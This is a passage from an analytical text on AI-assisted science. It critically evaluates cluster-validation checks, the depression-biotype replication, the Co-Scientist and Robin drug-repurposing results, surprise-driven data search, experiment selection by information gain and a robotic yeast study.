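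Simulated null data are the better choice for testing whether there are any groups at all. As with the gap statistic, the system runs the same clustering on the real data and on many artificial data sets without groups, and it can compare their results using any score, such as the silhouette. This is how we found above that a t of 13 is unremarkable. The result depends on the distribution used to simulate data without groups, though. If the real data form one lopsided hump and the simulations use a symmetrical bell curve, a small p-value may only reflect the lopsidedness.

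A third check is stability under resampling. Researchers leave out some patients, repeat the analysis, and see whether the rest stay in the same clusters. If patients change clusters whenever the sample changes slightly, nobody should base a treatment on their labels. But stability can't establish that separate groups exist. If 100 draws from a single group are split at the middle, removing one draw barely moves the middle, so almost every draw stays on its side.

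A new sample gives stronger evidence, especially if it comes from a different hospital or laboratory. It is best used by repeating the clustering from scratch and seeing whether the same groups appear. This protects against peculiarities of the first sample but not against problems that both samples share. K-means will split any bell curve near the middle, so two samples from the same curve will give matching clusters. The clusters in the new sample therefore have to pass the test against simulated null data too.

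Finally, we can test whether the clusters differ in an outcome that the clustering did not use, such as response to a drug. This is often the most relevant check for a doctor, and an ordinary statistical test will do if nobody used the outcome to choose the features or the number of clusters. However, a difference doesn't prove that there is a gap between the clusters. If we split people into two groups by height, the taller group will have bigger feet on average, even though height varies continuously.

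### Four subtypes of depression

Depression varies so much between patients that psychiatrists have long suspected it is several diseases. *Resting-state connectivity biomarkers define neurophysiological subtypes of depression* (Drysdale, Grosenick and colleagues, 2016) looked for these diseases in brain scans. The scans measured how closely activity in each pair of brain regions rose and fell together while a person lay at rest, which gave more than 33,000 measurements per person.

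The team searched for subtypes in 220 patients. They first kept the brain connections most closely related to the patients' scores for 17 symptoms, which left just under 180. They then used canonical correlation analysis, which finds a weighted sum of connections and a weighted sum of symptoms that correlate as strongly as possible. This gave each patient two brain scores, one related to loss of pleasure and the other to anxiety. Hierarchical clustering on these scores produced four clusters, each containing 20% to 34% of the patients.

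The supporting evidence looked strong. The brain scores closely matched the symptoms, with squared correlations of 0.91 and 0.95. Software could distinguish patients of each subtype from healthy people with a sensitivity and specificity of 82% to 93%. The subtypes also predicted which of 154 patients would respond to magnetic stimulation of the brain.

Dinga, Schmaal and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating the evidence for biotypes of depression*, repeated the subtype analysis on 187 Dutch patients with depression, anxiety or both. The original team supplied several details that the published description had left out. The first results were similar to the original ones. The two correlations were 0.99 and 0.97, and the usual scores were best for three clusters.

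They then checked how often such results occur by chance. For the correlations, they shuffled the symptom records so that scans and symptoms no longer belonged to the same people, then reran the whole analysis, including the choice of connections. They did this 1,999 times. For the clusters, they drew simulated patients from a single two-dimensional bell curve and clustered them in the same way.

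| Result for the Dutch patients | Value | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| First correlation between brain and symptoms | 0.99 | 0.64 |
| Second correlation | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Variation between clusters relative to variation within them | 109 | 0.45 |
| Silhouette | 0.34 | 0.19 |

The team had picked 150 of 37,675 connections because they matched the symptoms of these same patients. With almost as many connections as patients, the analysis could fit nearly anything, so even a correlation of 0.99 was unremarkable. A standard formula that doesn't account for this selection gave a p-value below 0.0001 for the same data. When Dinga and colleagues fitted the scores on nine tenths of the patients and applied them to the remaining tenth, the average correlations were 0.07 and −0.07. Leaving out a single patient dramatically changed the make-up of the scores and moved people between clusters.

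The original clusters may still be real, because the two studies used different patients and different symptom questionnaires. Drysdale and colleagues studied people in an active episode of treatment-resistant depression. In the Dutch group, a quarter had only an anxiety disorder and 18% were in remission, although leaving out the anxiety-only patients led to similar conclusions.

The criticism of the original method is harder to dismiss. Drysdale and colleagues did not test whether their patients could have come from one continuous distribution, and their significance test for the correlations did not account for the earlier selection of connections. They checked that the clusters were stable, but they resampled only after choosing the connections and computing the scores, the two steps that were unstable in the Dutch data.

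Some of the original evidence still stands, but it does not show that patients fall into separate clusters. Drysdale and colleagues used the scans of 92 further patients to assign them to the four clusters, and their symptoms resembled those of the original members. Dinga and colleagues accept that this would not happen if brain connections and symptoms were unrelated. However, it would also happen if patients varied continuously along the two scores. The same is true of the response to magnetic stimulation, which Dinga and colleagues did not try to reproduce. The high accuracy in recognising patients is not evidence of clusters either, because it reflects the difference between patients and healthy people, not gaps between groups of patients.

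Later studies have found different numbers of subtypes. HMP Global Learning Network reported on a study of 1,148 patients that found two. *Personalized brain circuit scores identify clinically distinct biotypes in depression and anxiety* (2024) found six among 801 people with depression or anxiety, using brain measures chosen from an existing theory. The six groups differed in symptoms, behavioural test results and response to several treatments, so the grouping may be useful even if there are no gaps between them.

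### A checklist for an unattended system

A system that clusters data without supervision should run the cheap checks first and stop at the first failure.

1. Before clustering, save the whole procedure: the choice of features, scaling, distance, algorithm, random seed and the rule for choosing K. Set some patients aside, and lock away at least one outcome that the clustering will not use.
2. Run the whole procedure on at least 1,000 simulated data sets without groups. If more than 5% of them score as well as the real data, report that there is no good evidence of groups.
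3. Repeat the whole procedure many times with a random tenth of the patients left out. If many patients change clusters, discard the labels.
4. Compare the clusters with the hospital, instrument, date and batch of each observation. If one of these matches the clusters closely, ask a person to investigate.
5. To claim that two particular clusters differ in the features that formed them, use a conditional test or data thinning, never an ordinary test. First run the chosen test on the simulated data from step 2 and confirm that its false positive rate is about 5% or lower.
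6. Assign the patients who were set aside to clusters by a fixed rule, then unlock the outcome and test it once. If it differs, report that the clusters predict the outcome.
7. Repeat steps 2 and 3 on patients from a different source. Report separate groups only if the same clusters appear there and pass both steps.
8. Keep a record of every clustering attempted, including the abandoned ones. A system that tries 50 versions and reports the best needs a further correction for the other 49.

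## Generating hypotheses with language models

Clustering can suggest that some observations belong together, but not why. For the pulmonary ionocyte, the explanation came from people who knew the research on frogs and fish. Language models can supply some of this background knowledge because their training text includes much of the scientific literature and they can search for more.

Language models often form a hypothesis by joining findings from separate papers. Suppose research on liver scarring suggests that enzymes called histone deacetylases help switch on the genes responsible, and cancer research shows that a drug called vorinostat blocks those enzymes. Together, these findings suggest that vorinostat might reduce scarring. A database, such as a list of approved drugs, can restrict the search to candidates a laboratory can obtain.

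Language models can generate hypotheses easily, but many of these are old, wrong or untestable. Most of the components in newer systems are there to separate the useful ones from the rest.

### Co-Scientist

Google's Co-Scientist is a group of agents that run on the same language model, Gemini 2.0, but have different instructions. Gottweis, Weng and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist*. A scientist writes a research goal and any constraints, and the agents then repeat the following cycle.

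1. **Generation.** One agent searches the web for papers, summarises them and proposes hypotheses. It also simulates debates between experts and looks for intermediate assumptions that would lead to a discovery if they were true.
2. **Criticism.** A reviewing agent quickly discards hypotheses with obvious flaws. It compares the rest with the literature, breaks them down into their assumptions and judges each assumption separately.
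3. **Ranking.** Another agent compares the hypotheses in pairs and picks a winner each time. For the leading hypotheses, it simulates a debate before deciding.
4. **Revision.** A further agent combines, simplifies or alters the leaders. Each revision enters the tournament as a new competitor and the original stays in, so a bad revision can't destroy a good idea.
5. **Feedback.** The last agent summarises the criticisms that keep coming up and adds them to the other agents' instructions.

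At the end, the scientist gets a ranked list and decides what to test.

The ranking uses Elo ratings, which come from chess. Every new hypothesis starts at 1,200. If hypotheses A and B have ratings R_A and R_B, the expected probability that A wins is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

After the match, A's rating changes by K × (S − E), where S is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and K is a constant that scales the change. If a new hypothesis rated 1,200 is matched against one rated 1,400, E is 0.24 for the new hypothesis. With K = 32, a common value in chess, a win would add 24 points to its rating and a loss would subtract 8.

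### What the tournament measures

A rating measures how often the language model picks a hypothesis over others in the same tournament and contains no new evidence about the world. If every hypothesis in the tournament is wrong, one will still come first, and no formula converts its rating into a probability that it is true.

Gottweis and colleagues ran the system on 203 research goals and found that the best ratings kept rising as it spent more time on a goal. The same model wrote and rated the hypotheses, and it tended to rate later ones above earlier ones. Some of the rise may only reflect a closer match to what the model rates highly, because the system adds recurring criticisms from the ratings to the instructions for writing hypotheses.

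In a small check, human experts ranked the answers of four AI systems from 1 (best) to 4 for 11 goals. Co-Scientist had the best average rank, at 2.36, but random ranking would give every system an average of about 2.5.

The team also measured how well the reviewing agent recognises correct answers, using the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect judgement gives 1. On problems the team constructed, feedback raised the AUC from 0.52 to 0.60. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, the AUC was about 0.65 at best. Newer models would probably do better, but a reviewer at this level lets many wrong hypotheses through.

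Searching the literature made a much bigger difference to judgements of novelty. The reviewing agent gave already published ideas an average novelty score of 6.1 out of 10 without search and 2.4 with it. Co-Scientist relies on open-access papers, though, so an idea that appeared only behind a paywall may still look new.

### Leukaemia drugs

The first laboratory test was of existing drugs that might treat acute myeloid leukaemia. Co-Scientist ranked candidates from a list of 2,300 approved drugs, and oncologists chose five of its top 30. Three of the five (binimetinib, pacritinib and cerivastatin) slowed the growth of leukaemia cells in the laboratory.

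Three successes out of five are hard to judge because Gottweis and colleagues report no comparison set of drugs chosen at random or by another method. If 30% of comparable drugs would have worked, five picked at random would include at least three successes 16% of the time. The oncologists also deserve part of the credit, since they chose the final five.

These three ideas were not new either. A clinical trial had already tested binimetinib in leukaemia, and the drug did little for patients who had relapsed after a lot of earlier treatment. Co-Scientist responded by proposing it for patients who had not yet had any treatment. But when the team later asked for a more detailed clinical analysis, the system recommended binimetinib for frail patients who had already had a lot of treatment, a group much like the one in the trial.

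To test novelty more strictly, the team asked for drugs with no earlier laboratory evidence against this leukaemia. Experts tested three candidates in the laboratory, and one, KIRA6, had a clear effect. The table shows the concentration needed to halve the growth of each type of cell, so lower numbers mean a stronger effect.

| Cells | KIRA6 concentration (nanomolar) |
|---|---|
| KG-1a (leukaemia) | 10 |
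| NOMO-1 (leukaemia) | 144 |
| TK6 (control, not leukaemia) | 180 |
| HL-60 (leukaemia) | 870 |
| MOLM-13 (leukaemia) | 1,750 |

Clinical Laboratory International's *Co-Scientist and Robin AI agents deliver validated leukaemia and eye disease drug* (2026) reported that KIRA6 killed leukaemia cells at concentrations up to 18 times lower than those that harmed healthy cells. This was true of the KG-1a line, but two of the four leukaemia lines were much less sensitive than the control cells, so a dose strong enough to stop them would affect the control cells even more. Gottweis and colleagues suggest that the drug may suit leukaemias made up of primitive, stem-like cells. They formed this hypothesis after seeing the results, so it must be tested separately on other cells of that kind.

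The idea was also only partly new. Researchers studying this leukaemia had already investigated the protein that KIRA6 blocks, though not with this drug. Co-Scientist found that work and rated its own proposal moderately novel, which seems fair.

### Liver scarring

The liver test did compare Co-Scientist's choices with a scientist's. Guan, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *AI‐Assisted Drug Re‐Purposing for Human Liver Fibrosis*, asked Co-Scientist how changes in the packaging and chemical marking of DNA might contribute to fibrosis, the build-up of scar tissue. It suggested three proteins to target. Gary Peltz, the Stanford scientist who co-led the study, picked two others from the literature.

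The team tested drugs against all five targets on organoids, tiny clumps of human liver tissue grown from stem cells. They triggered scarring with a signalling protein called TGFβ. Cells that produce collagen, the main material of scars, glowed under the microscope, and a stain for cell nuclei showed whether a drug was killing cells.

Drugs against two of Co-Scientist's three targets blocked the scarring without poisoning the cells. One of them, vorinostat, is already an approved cancer drug. The drug against the third target failed and was toxic, and neither of Peltz's choices worked.

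Two of Co-Scientist's three picks worked and neither of the scientist's two did, but five targets are too few to be decisive. If two of the five work and the choices are otherwise random, both will be among Co-Scientist's three picks 30% of the time. One scientist is also a weak baseline. A better study would have several experts and several AI systems each pick 20 targets, without telling the people running the tests who had picked what.

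Guan and colleagues write that nobody had considered vorinostat as a treatment for liver fibrosis. They also cite earlier experiments in which it reduced fibrosis in rodents, so the idea had been neglected but wasn't new. Because they added the drugs at the same time as TGFβ, the experiment shows that vorinostat can prevent scarring in organoids, but most patients already have scars when they see a doctor. The organoids also lacked immune cells, which play an important part in liver disease.

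### Gene transfer between bacteria

The most widely reported test concerned cf-PICIs, stretches of DNA that move between bacteria and can carry genes for antibiotic resistance. cf-PICIs build their own protein shells, but a shell needs a tail to get its DNA into a cell. José Penadés's team at Imperial College London wanted to know how the same cf-PICIs had reached so many species. The team's experiments, published later (He, Patkowski and colleagues, 2025), showed that the shells take tails from phages (viruses that infect bacteria) of unrelated species.

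Before his team published its result, Penadés put the question to Co-Scientist. Within two days it returned five ranked explanations, and the top one matched the team's result (Google DeepMind, *Conjecture Machines*, 2026). Gottweis, Penadés and colleagues (2025) add in *AI mirrors experimental science to uncover a novel mechanism of gene transfer* that some of the other four explanations led to new lines of research in their laboratories.

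The design is clever because an unpublished answer works like held-out data. But the people who wrote the prompt knew the answer and may have unintentionally narrowed the search. According to Horizons' *A new AI can generate correct hypotheses* (2025), the system received the research question, along with the introduction and reference list from the team's paper. Penadés's team had also reported in 2023 that cf-PICIs take tails from phages. The remaining step was to extend this finding to phages of other species, which is a real insight but a much smaller advance than "solved a ten-year mystery" suggests.

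The test also covered only one question. To find out how often Co-Scientist's top answer is right, researchers would need to test the system on dozens of unpublished results, including some where the obvious explanation turned out to be wrong.

### Robin and ripasudil

Co-Scientist stops after proposing hypotheses, but Robin, a system from the research organisation FutureHouse, also analyses experimental results and uses them to propose the next experiments. Two of its agents, Crow and Falcon, search the literature, and a third, Finch, analyses laboratory data.

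FutureHouse asked Robin for treatments for dry age-related macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness. The disease damages a layer of cells behind the retina that clears debris from the light-sensing cells. Robin proposed speeding up this clearance, suggested drugs that might do so, and recommended a way to test them. People then ran the experiments, and Finch analysed the data. The *Nature* paper's abstract, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Robin (it's happening)* (2026), calls the approach "semi-autonomous".

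After a first round of results, Robin proposed ripasudil, a glaucoma drug used in Japan. Clinical Laboratory International reports that in the follow-up test, cells given ripasudil took up 1.89 times as much material as cells given only the solvent, DMSO. Robin also suggested measuring gene activity, which showed a threefold rise in ABCA1, a gene that moves fats out of cells and that earlier research had linked to the disease. Human analysts working from the same raw data confirmed Finch's conclusions. The rise in ABCA1 could explain the increased uptake, or it could be a side effect. One way to find out would be to block the gene and see whether ripasudil still increases uptake.

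The 1.89-fold increase was measured in cells in a dish. According to *Robin* (Ghareeb, 2026), the team also confirmed findings in retinal cells taken directly from human tissue, which is better evidence than a laboratory cell line alone. But nobody has shown that faster clearance slows the disease, or that patients who take ripasudil keep more of their sight.

To treat dry macular degeneration, enough ripasudil would also have to reach the back of the eye, whereas doctors use it to treat glaucoma at the front. *Liposome Encapsulation Enhances Ripasudil Therapeutic Efficacy Against Proliferative Vitreoretinal Diseases* reports that ripasudil is not very stable in the eye and that small drug molecules don't last long there. The most relevant animal evidence concerns wet macular degeneration, in which abnormal blood vessels grow under the retina. In *RPE With ROCK-Mediated Epithelial-Mesenchymal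 Transition as a Key Contributor of Subretinal Fibrosis*, repeated injections into the eyes of mice reduced scarring by more than 40%. This result is encouraging for the wet form but provides little evidence about the dry form.

Robin's developers say that the drug needs preclinical studies and clinical trials. They estimate that the system cut the time spent thinking in one cycle of discovery from roughly 900 hours to less than two. The estimate doesn't include growing the cells or running a trial, which now take up nearly all of the time.

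Some critics called the idea obvious in retrospect. Olivier Elemento of Weill Cornell Medicine, who wrote *Nature*'s commentary on both systems, similarly argued that their successful hypotheses largely recombine known facts. I don't think this criticism is fatal, since a useful recombination can still help patients.

### Searching data for surprises

A language model can also look for hypotheses in a data set. AutoDiscovery, from the Allen Institute for AI, proposes a hypothesis about the data, writes and runs code to test it, and scores the result by how much it changes the model's belief. This score is called Bayesian surprise.

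To measure belief, the system asks the model many times whether the hypothesis is true, once before it sees the result and again afterwards. If the share of "yes" answers goes from p to q, a simplified version of the score is

surprise = q × log₂(q/p) + (1 − q) × log₂((1 − q)/(1 − p))

The full version uses a probability distribution for each belief instead of a single number.

In an invented data set of school records, the share of "yes" answers might rise from 80% to 90% for the hypothesis that pupils who miss more lessons get lower marks, giving a score of 0.05. For the hypothesis that pupils who live further from school get higher marks, the share might rise from 20% to 90%, giving a score of 1.65. AutoDiscovery would then explore more hypotheses related to distance.

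Suppose one selective school didn't record distances, and its software filled in 999 kilometres for every pupil. The correlation between distance and marks is in the data, and the code that found it is correct, but the finding is worthless. The score doesn't separate this error from a discovery, because both produce a strong result that the model didn't predict. Testing follow-up hypotheses would make things worse, since many of the tests would seem to confirm the finding because of the same error.

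Searching for surprising results also favours the findings that most need checking, because they are more likely to be due to chance. Suppose the system tests 1,000 hypotheses that the model considers unlikely, and only 20 are true. If the tests have 80% power and a 5% false positive rate, the system finds 16 of the true hypotheses but also accepts 49 false ones, so about three quarters of its surprising findings are wrong. If 600 of the 1,000 were true, only 20 of its 500 findings would be wrong, but few of the findings would be surprising.

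### A literature that leaves out failures

Systems that read papers draw on a biased record because scientists publish successes more readily than failures. In *Dead Science Walking*, Chauhan (2026) argues that AI systems could make this bias worse.

The main example is ego depletion, the theory that self-control draws on a limited supply, so resisting one temptation makes the next harder to resist. Many early experiments supported it, but a large 2016 replication across many laboratories found little evidence for it. Chauhan imagines someone asking an AI system in 2026 for ways to improve self-control. If the system's search returns mostly the early papers, it can write a convincing but wrong proposal based on ego depletion without making anything up, and an automated judge may reward the proposal for its many citations.

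Chauhan did not run this hypothetical example on any system. It may also be too easy, because the failed replication is famous and a good search should find it. Unpublished failures are more dangerous because no search can find them.

Chauhan also estimates the size of the problem using the "null result gap", which is the share of published hypotheses that the literature presents as successful minus the share that are true. For psychology, Chauhan puts these shares at 92% and 36%, a gap of 56 percentage points. This estimate is rough because the 36% is the share of 100 studies that other researchers replicated, and a true effect can fail to replicate if the new study has too little statistical power.

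Chauhan then assumes that searching the literature multiplies the bias by 1.4, writing up the evidence by 1.3 and automated judging by 1.2, for a combined factor of 2.18. Research on related biases inspired these multipliers, but nobody has measured them in an AI system that does science. Multiplying the psychology gap by 2.18 gives 1.22, but a difference between two shares cannot exceed 1. Chauhan calls the result an index, but it is unclear what it would predict. *Dead Science Walking* is an argument with illustrative numbers and no new measurements.

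Evidence supports parts of the argument. Chauhan cites a study in which ChatGPT wrote 6,510 quality reports on 217 papers that had been retracted or raised other serious concerns, and none mentioned these problems. Gottweis and colleagues also list poor access to negative results among Co-Scientist's limitations. Chauhan's most useful proposal is a searchable database of failed experiments, including their methods and effect sizes, so that a system can check what has already been tried.

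### Which checks each source needs

| Source of hypotheses | Good for | Common errors | Checks before an experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clustering | Finding groups that nobody has described | Dividing a continuous range; instrument faults | Simulated data without groups; comparison with batch and instrument |
| Language models that read papers | Explanations and treatments that connect separate fields | Old or refuted ideas; invented facts | Reading the cited papers; searching for earlier attempts, retractions and failures |
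| Searching data for surprises | Relationships that nobody thought to look for | Faulty data or code; chance | Inspecting the raw data; rewriting the analysis independently; held-out data |

A hypothesis that a language model draws only from papers has an advantage over a cluster, because a new experiment can test it with an ordinary p-value, as in Adam's yeast experiments. But the papers it came from can't also count as independent confirmation. If Co-Scientist's reviewing agent finds support for a hypothesis in the same literature that produced it, this shows consistency with that literature, and treating it as a test would be a form of double dipping.

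The methods also work well together. Guan and colleagues used k-means to sort images of 16,333 organoids into eight clusters, then compared how the organoids from each drug treatment were spread across them. Two drugs that block the scarring signal gave a pattern close to that of healthy organoids, while vorinostat gave a distinctive pattern. The language model had suggested why vorinostat might work, and the clustering suggested that it works differently from the other drugs. The team could then investigate that difference by measuring gene activity in single cells.

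## Designing and running experiments that can refute the hypothesis

Guan and colleagues could test vorinostat because they could add it to some organoids and withhold it from others. Much of the data that AI systems search for hypotheses comes from measuring things that varied together, without any such intervention. Such data can show that two things are related, but often not which one causes the other.

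### What observation leaves open

In an invented example, a robot checks 800 yeast cultures for high levels of arginine (an amino acid), activity of a certain protein, and fast growth. The protein is active in half of the cultures. Of these, 80% have high arginine and 80% grow fast. In the other half, both figures are 20%. Among cultures with the same protein activity, arginine and growth are unrelated.

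Across all the cultures, 68% of those with high arginine grow fast, compared with 32% of the rest. It would be tempting to conclude that arginine speeds up growth, but three causal structures produce exactly the same percentages:

- Arginine activates the protein, and the protein speeds up growth.
- The protein raises arginine and, separately, speeds up growth.
- Fast growth activates the protein, and the protein raises arginine.

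Measuring more cultures would not distinguish the three structures, because they imply the same value for every percentage that the robot could observe. Observation does rule out some other structures, such as one in which arginine and growth each activate the protein but have no other connection. In that case, arginine and growth would be unrelated across the 800 cultures as a whole.

To separate the remaining three, the robot has to intervene, setting a variable itself instead of just recording it. It could raise or lower arginine, or switch the protein on or off.

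| True structure | Fast growth with arginine set high / low | High arginine with protein on / off | Fast growth with protein on / off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arginine → protein → growth | 68% / 32% | 50% / 50% | 80% / 20% |
| Arginine ← protein → growth | 50% / 50% | 80% / 20% | 80% / 20% |
| Arginine ← protein ← growth | 50% / 50% | 80% / 20% | 50% / 50% |

Changing arginine shows whether it affects growth. If it doesn't, the robot still can't determine whether the protein drives growth or growth drives the protein. Switching the protein on and off distinguishes all three structures in one experiment.

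The robot must choose at random which cultures get which treatment. If it treats the freshest cultures first, their freshness may explain why they grow faster. Random choice protects against this and against causes nobody has thought of.

The intervention must also change only what it is supposed to change. A drug that switches the protein on might also be slightly poisonous. A negative control, a comparison in which the hypothesis predicts no effect, can reveal this problem. For example, the robot could give the drug to a strain that lacks the protein. If that strain's growth changes too, the drug is affecting growth in some other way.

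### Choosing the next experiment

A machine with several rival hypotheses needs a way to decide which experiment to run first. The usual approach is to estimate how much each experiment would reduce its uncertainty. If hypothesis h has probability p(h), the uncertainty is

H = −Σₕ p(h) log₂ p(h)

The unit is the bit. Two equally likely hypotheses give one bit of uncertainty, four give two bits, and a certainty gives zero. The expected information gain of experiment e is the present uncertainty minus the average uncertainty that will remain afterwards:

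gain(e) = H(now) − Σₒ p(o | e) × H(after o)

where o runs over the possible outcomes and p(o | e) is the probability of each.

Suppose earlier research gives a 50% probability to the structure in which arginine drives growth through the protein, and 25% to each of the other two. The uncertainty is then 1.5 bits. Adding arginine costs 100, and building a strain with a switchable protein costs 180. Assume for now that both experiments have enough replicates to give a clear result.

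- *Adding arginine.* There is a 50% chance that growth changes, which leaves one hypothesis and no uncertainty. Otherwise two equally likely hypotheses remain, with one bit of uncertainty. The average is 0.5 bits, so the expected gain is 1 bit.
- *Switching the protein.* Every outcome identifies the right hypothesis, so the expected gain is the full 1.5 bits.

In *Automating Hypothesis Generation and Testing*, Brunnsåker (2025) suggests choosing the experiment with the most expected information per unit of cost. Adding arginine has an expected yield of 1 bit per 100 units of cost, compared with 0.83 bits for switching the protein, so this rule would pick arginine.

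Running the arginine experiment first is slightly worse than switching the protein straight away. Half of the time, it leaves two hypotheses and the machine has to switch the protein anyway, so the expected total is 100 + 0.5 × 180 = 190, compared with 180. A rule that considers only the next experiment can miss this. King's team therefore had its robot minimise the total cost of identifying the genes, as *A review of active learning approaches to experimental design* describes.

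Noise also lowers an experiment's expected gain. If the arginine experiment gives a misleading result 10% of the time, its expected gain falls from 1 bit to 0.53. The two outcomes are still equally likely beforehand, but nearly half of the uncertainty now comes from noise. Brunnsåker's formula measures only how uncertain the outcome is, so it would still give this experiment a full bit, as it would a coin toss. The formula is safe only when each hypothesis predicts one definite outcome.

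The best yes-or-no experiments split the hypotheses evenly. *Boolean matrix logic programming for active learning of gene functions* (2024) explains that such an experiment rejects up to half of them whatever the result, so the number of experiments needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of hypotheses. If exactly one of 1,933 hypotheses were true, 11 perfect experiments could find it. This approach doesn't work when any number of the hypotheses may be true, because refuting one then provides little information about the others.

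Information gain also measures only how well an experiment distinguishes between the hypotheses on the list. Adam could have chosen its experiments perfectly and still been wrong about BCY1, because its model could not represent the right explanation.

Language models can also choose experiments without calculating any of this. In *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?*, Rowstron and Chadha (2026) of ARIA, a British research funding agency, tested how well models choose them. They gave their agent, Albert, simulated instruments in five invented worlds. Each world had about five hidden rules that differed from those on Earth, so Albert couldn't answer from memory. In a world of causal relationships with random noise, Albert found every relationship when running on Gemini 3.5 Flash and all but one on GPT-5.5. In the ecology, physics and genetics worlds, it found no more than three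 of the five rules with either model. These scores are generous because Rowstron and Chadha counted only the best of three runs and did not penalise false rules.

In a second test, Albert had to find the best mixture of 40 ingredients. Measurements were noisy, and each experiment after the first 15 reduced the score. When the models could write their own analysis code, Gemini 3.1 found the best materials on average but ran about 159 experiments per attempt, compared with about 35 for GPT-5.4. More tools did not reliably improve scores, because some models spent their time debugging or running searches that were too large.

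A machine should repeat its most promising experiments. If it measures 100 equally good materials and the readings have a standard deviation of 5 points, the highest reading will be about 12 or 13 points too high. A second measurement of that material would usually expose the error.

### The Chalmers yeast study

King's group at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden took hypotheses from observational data and tested them by intervention. Their five-step process, described in *Agentic AI integrated with scientific knowledge* (Brunnsåker, Gower and colleagues, 2026), combined a rule-mining program, language models and a laboratory robot called Eve.

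1. **Mining rules.** Software searched about 60,000 recorded relations between yeast genes, traits and chemicals for recurring patterns. It found 735 rules, of which 390 picked out distinct sets of strains in an earlier survey. That survey had measured amino acids in 4,678 strains, each lacking one gene.
2. **Forming hypotheses.** A regression estimated how strongly each rule was associated with each amino acid. This gave 1,933 hypotheses about 16 amino acids.
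3. **Planning.** GPT-4o, a language model from 2024, explained each selected hypothesis and drafted several plans. A second agent picked the best plan, and a third turned it into instructions for the machines. Software checked these against the original hypothesis.
4. **Growing the yeast.** Robots filled the plates and grew the cultures for 20 hours, with about ten replicates of each condition.
5. **Measuring.** An optical reader tracked growth, and a mass spectrometer, which identifies molecules largely by their mass, measured what had accumulated in the cells.

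According to one rule, strains with poor resistance to lithium tended to contain little arginine. The experiment was designed to test the hypothesis that extra arginine would restore their resistance. The hypothesis doesn't follow from the rule, because a missing gene could lower both arginine and resistance without either affecting the other.

Each experiment combined an amino acid supplement with something that stresses yeast, such as caffeine or an acid. It also included a negative control, usually an amino acid that the regression had not linked to the trait. If the control had the same effect as the supplement, the effect was probably a general result of feeding the yeast amino acids.

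The important quantity was the interaction, the difference between the combined effect and the effect expected from caffeine and arginine separately. Caffeine alone reduced growth by 53.4%, and arginine alone reduced it by 2.5% for each millimole per litre. If these effects were independent, yeast given caffeine and 5 millimoles per litre of arginine would grow about 41% as much as untreated yeast. But the interaction cut growth by a further 19% for each millimole per litre, reducing the figure to about 14%.

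### Nine hypotheses

The team assessed nine hypotheses. Seven came from the mined rules and were tested in new experiments. The eighth came from the results of an earlier experiment, and the ninth needed no new experiment because the database already held suitable data.

| | Supplement and stress | Predicted resistance | Observed resistance | Did the supplement accumulate in the cells? | Was the effect specific? |
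|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Arginine, caffeine | Lower | Lower | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | Glutamate, spermine | Lower | Lower | Unclear | Yes |
| 3 | Glutamate, formic acid | Lower | Higher | Unclear | No |
| 4 | Glutamine, acetic acid | Higher | Lower | Conflicting reports | No |
| 5 | Lysine, concentrated sucrose | Lower | Higher | Yes | Yes |
| 6 | Arginine, lithium | Higher | Unclear | Yes | No |
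| 7 | Proline, lactic acid | Higher | Unclear | Yes | No |
| 8 | Aminoadipate, formic acid | Higher | Higher | No, it fell | Yes |
| 9 | Proline, formic acid | Lower | Unclear | Unclear | No |

The paper's results table contradicts its text on two hypotheses. For hypothesis 3, the predicted and observed directions in the table are the reverse of those in the text, though the prediction and observation disagree in both versions. For hypothesis 4, glutamine accumulated according to the table but not according to the text.

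Three of the nine showed the predicted effect on resistance: arginine with caffeine, glutamate with spermine, and aminoadipate with formic acid. Only arginine with caffeine also showed the predicted accumulation.

Without the negative controls, the software could have reported two effects as special properties of the supplements. Glutamate seemed to protect yeast from formic acid, raising growth by 9.5% per millimole, which compounds to about 150% at 10 millimoles. But the same dose of alanine, the control, raised growth by 486%. Glutamine made acetic acid more harmful, and leucine, its control, did so by almost the same amount.

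Even in the caffeine experiment, the alanine control reduced growth by 31.6% more than its separate effect predicted, compared with about 65% for the same dose of arginine. Other amino acids may therefore share some of arginine's effect.

The spermine experiment tested the hypothesis that glutamate reduces cells' resistance to spermine, but the control may have provided better evidence than the planned test. Adding glutamate made spermine more harmful, as predicted, but glutamate did not measurably accumulate in the cells. Alanine, the control, lowered the glutamate in the cells and raised their resistance by 45.5%. This fits the hypothesis, though alanine may have helped in some other way.

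The aminoadipate result is the weakest of the three. Aminoadipate and formic acid are each highly toxic to yeast, and "partial rescue" means only that the combination was less harmful than expected from their separate effects. Brunnsåker and colleagues warn that saturation may have affected this result. For example, suppose formic acid reduces growth to 20% of normal and aminoadipate reduces it to 50%. If the compounds don't interact, together they should reduce it to 10%. But if the instrument can't measure growth below 15%, the combination will look milder than expected.

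Brunnsåker and colleagues do not describe correcting their p-values for the number of tests. If none of the nine effects existed, the chance of at least one reaching p < 0.05 in the predicted direction would be about 20%. The caffeine result, with a p-value below 0.001, would remain significant after a correction for nine tests. The aminoadipate result might not, because they report only that its p-value is below 0.05.

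Luck of this kind is unlikely to explain all three successes, but the eight new experiments together raise a more serious doubt. Six found a significant interaction, three in the predicted direction and three in the opposite direction, which is what we would expect from random guessing. Amino acids often seem to change how yeast copes with stress, so finding an interaction is not impressive by itself. Six results are too few to show that the mined rules are useless, but they provide no evidence that the rules can predict the direction of an effect.

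In the university's announcement, *AI scientist autonomously generates and validates new biological discoveries*, Wik (2026) calls the system a closed-loop laboratory. The system closed the loop once, when a regression after the formic acid experiment linked aminoadipate to growth and this link became hypothesis 8. But according to Brunnsåker's thesis, the system did not explicitly update its own models and made too little use of its results. It also applied information gain only loosely, by asking a language model to favour informative hypotheses. The software ranked the mined hypotheses by the strength of their statistical associations, not by how uncertain their outcomes were.

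People still did a fair amount of work:

- They decided what kinds of hypothesis and experiment the system could consider.
- They prepared the stock solutions and the reference samples for the mass spectrometer.
- They moved some plates between machines, and carried scripts and data between computers that had no network connection.
- They reviewed every experimental plan for safety before it ran, which is a form of sign-off.

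Gower (2026), in *Knowledge models and inference frameworks for scientific discovery*, adds that people also restocked supplies.

### When a prediction fails

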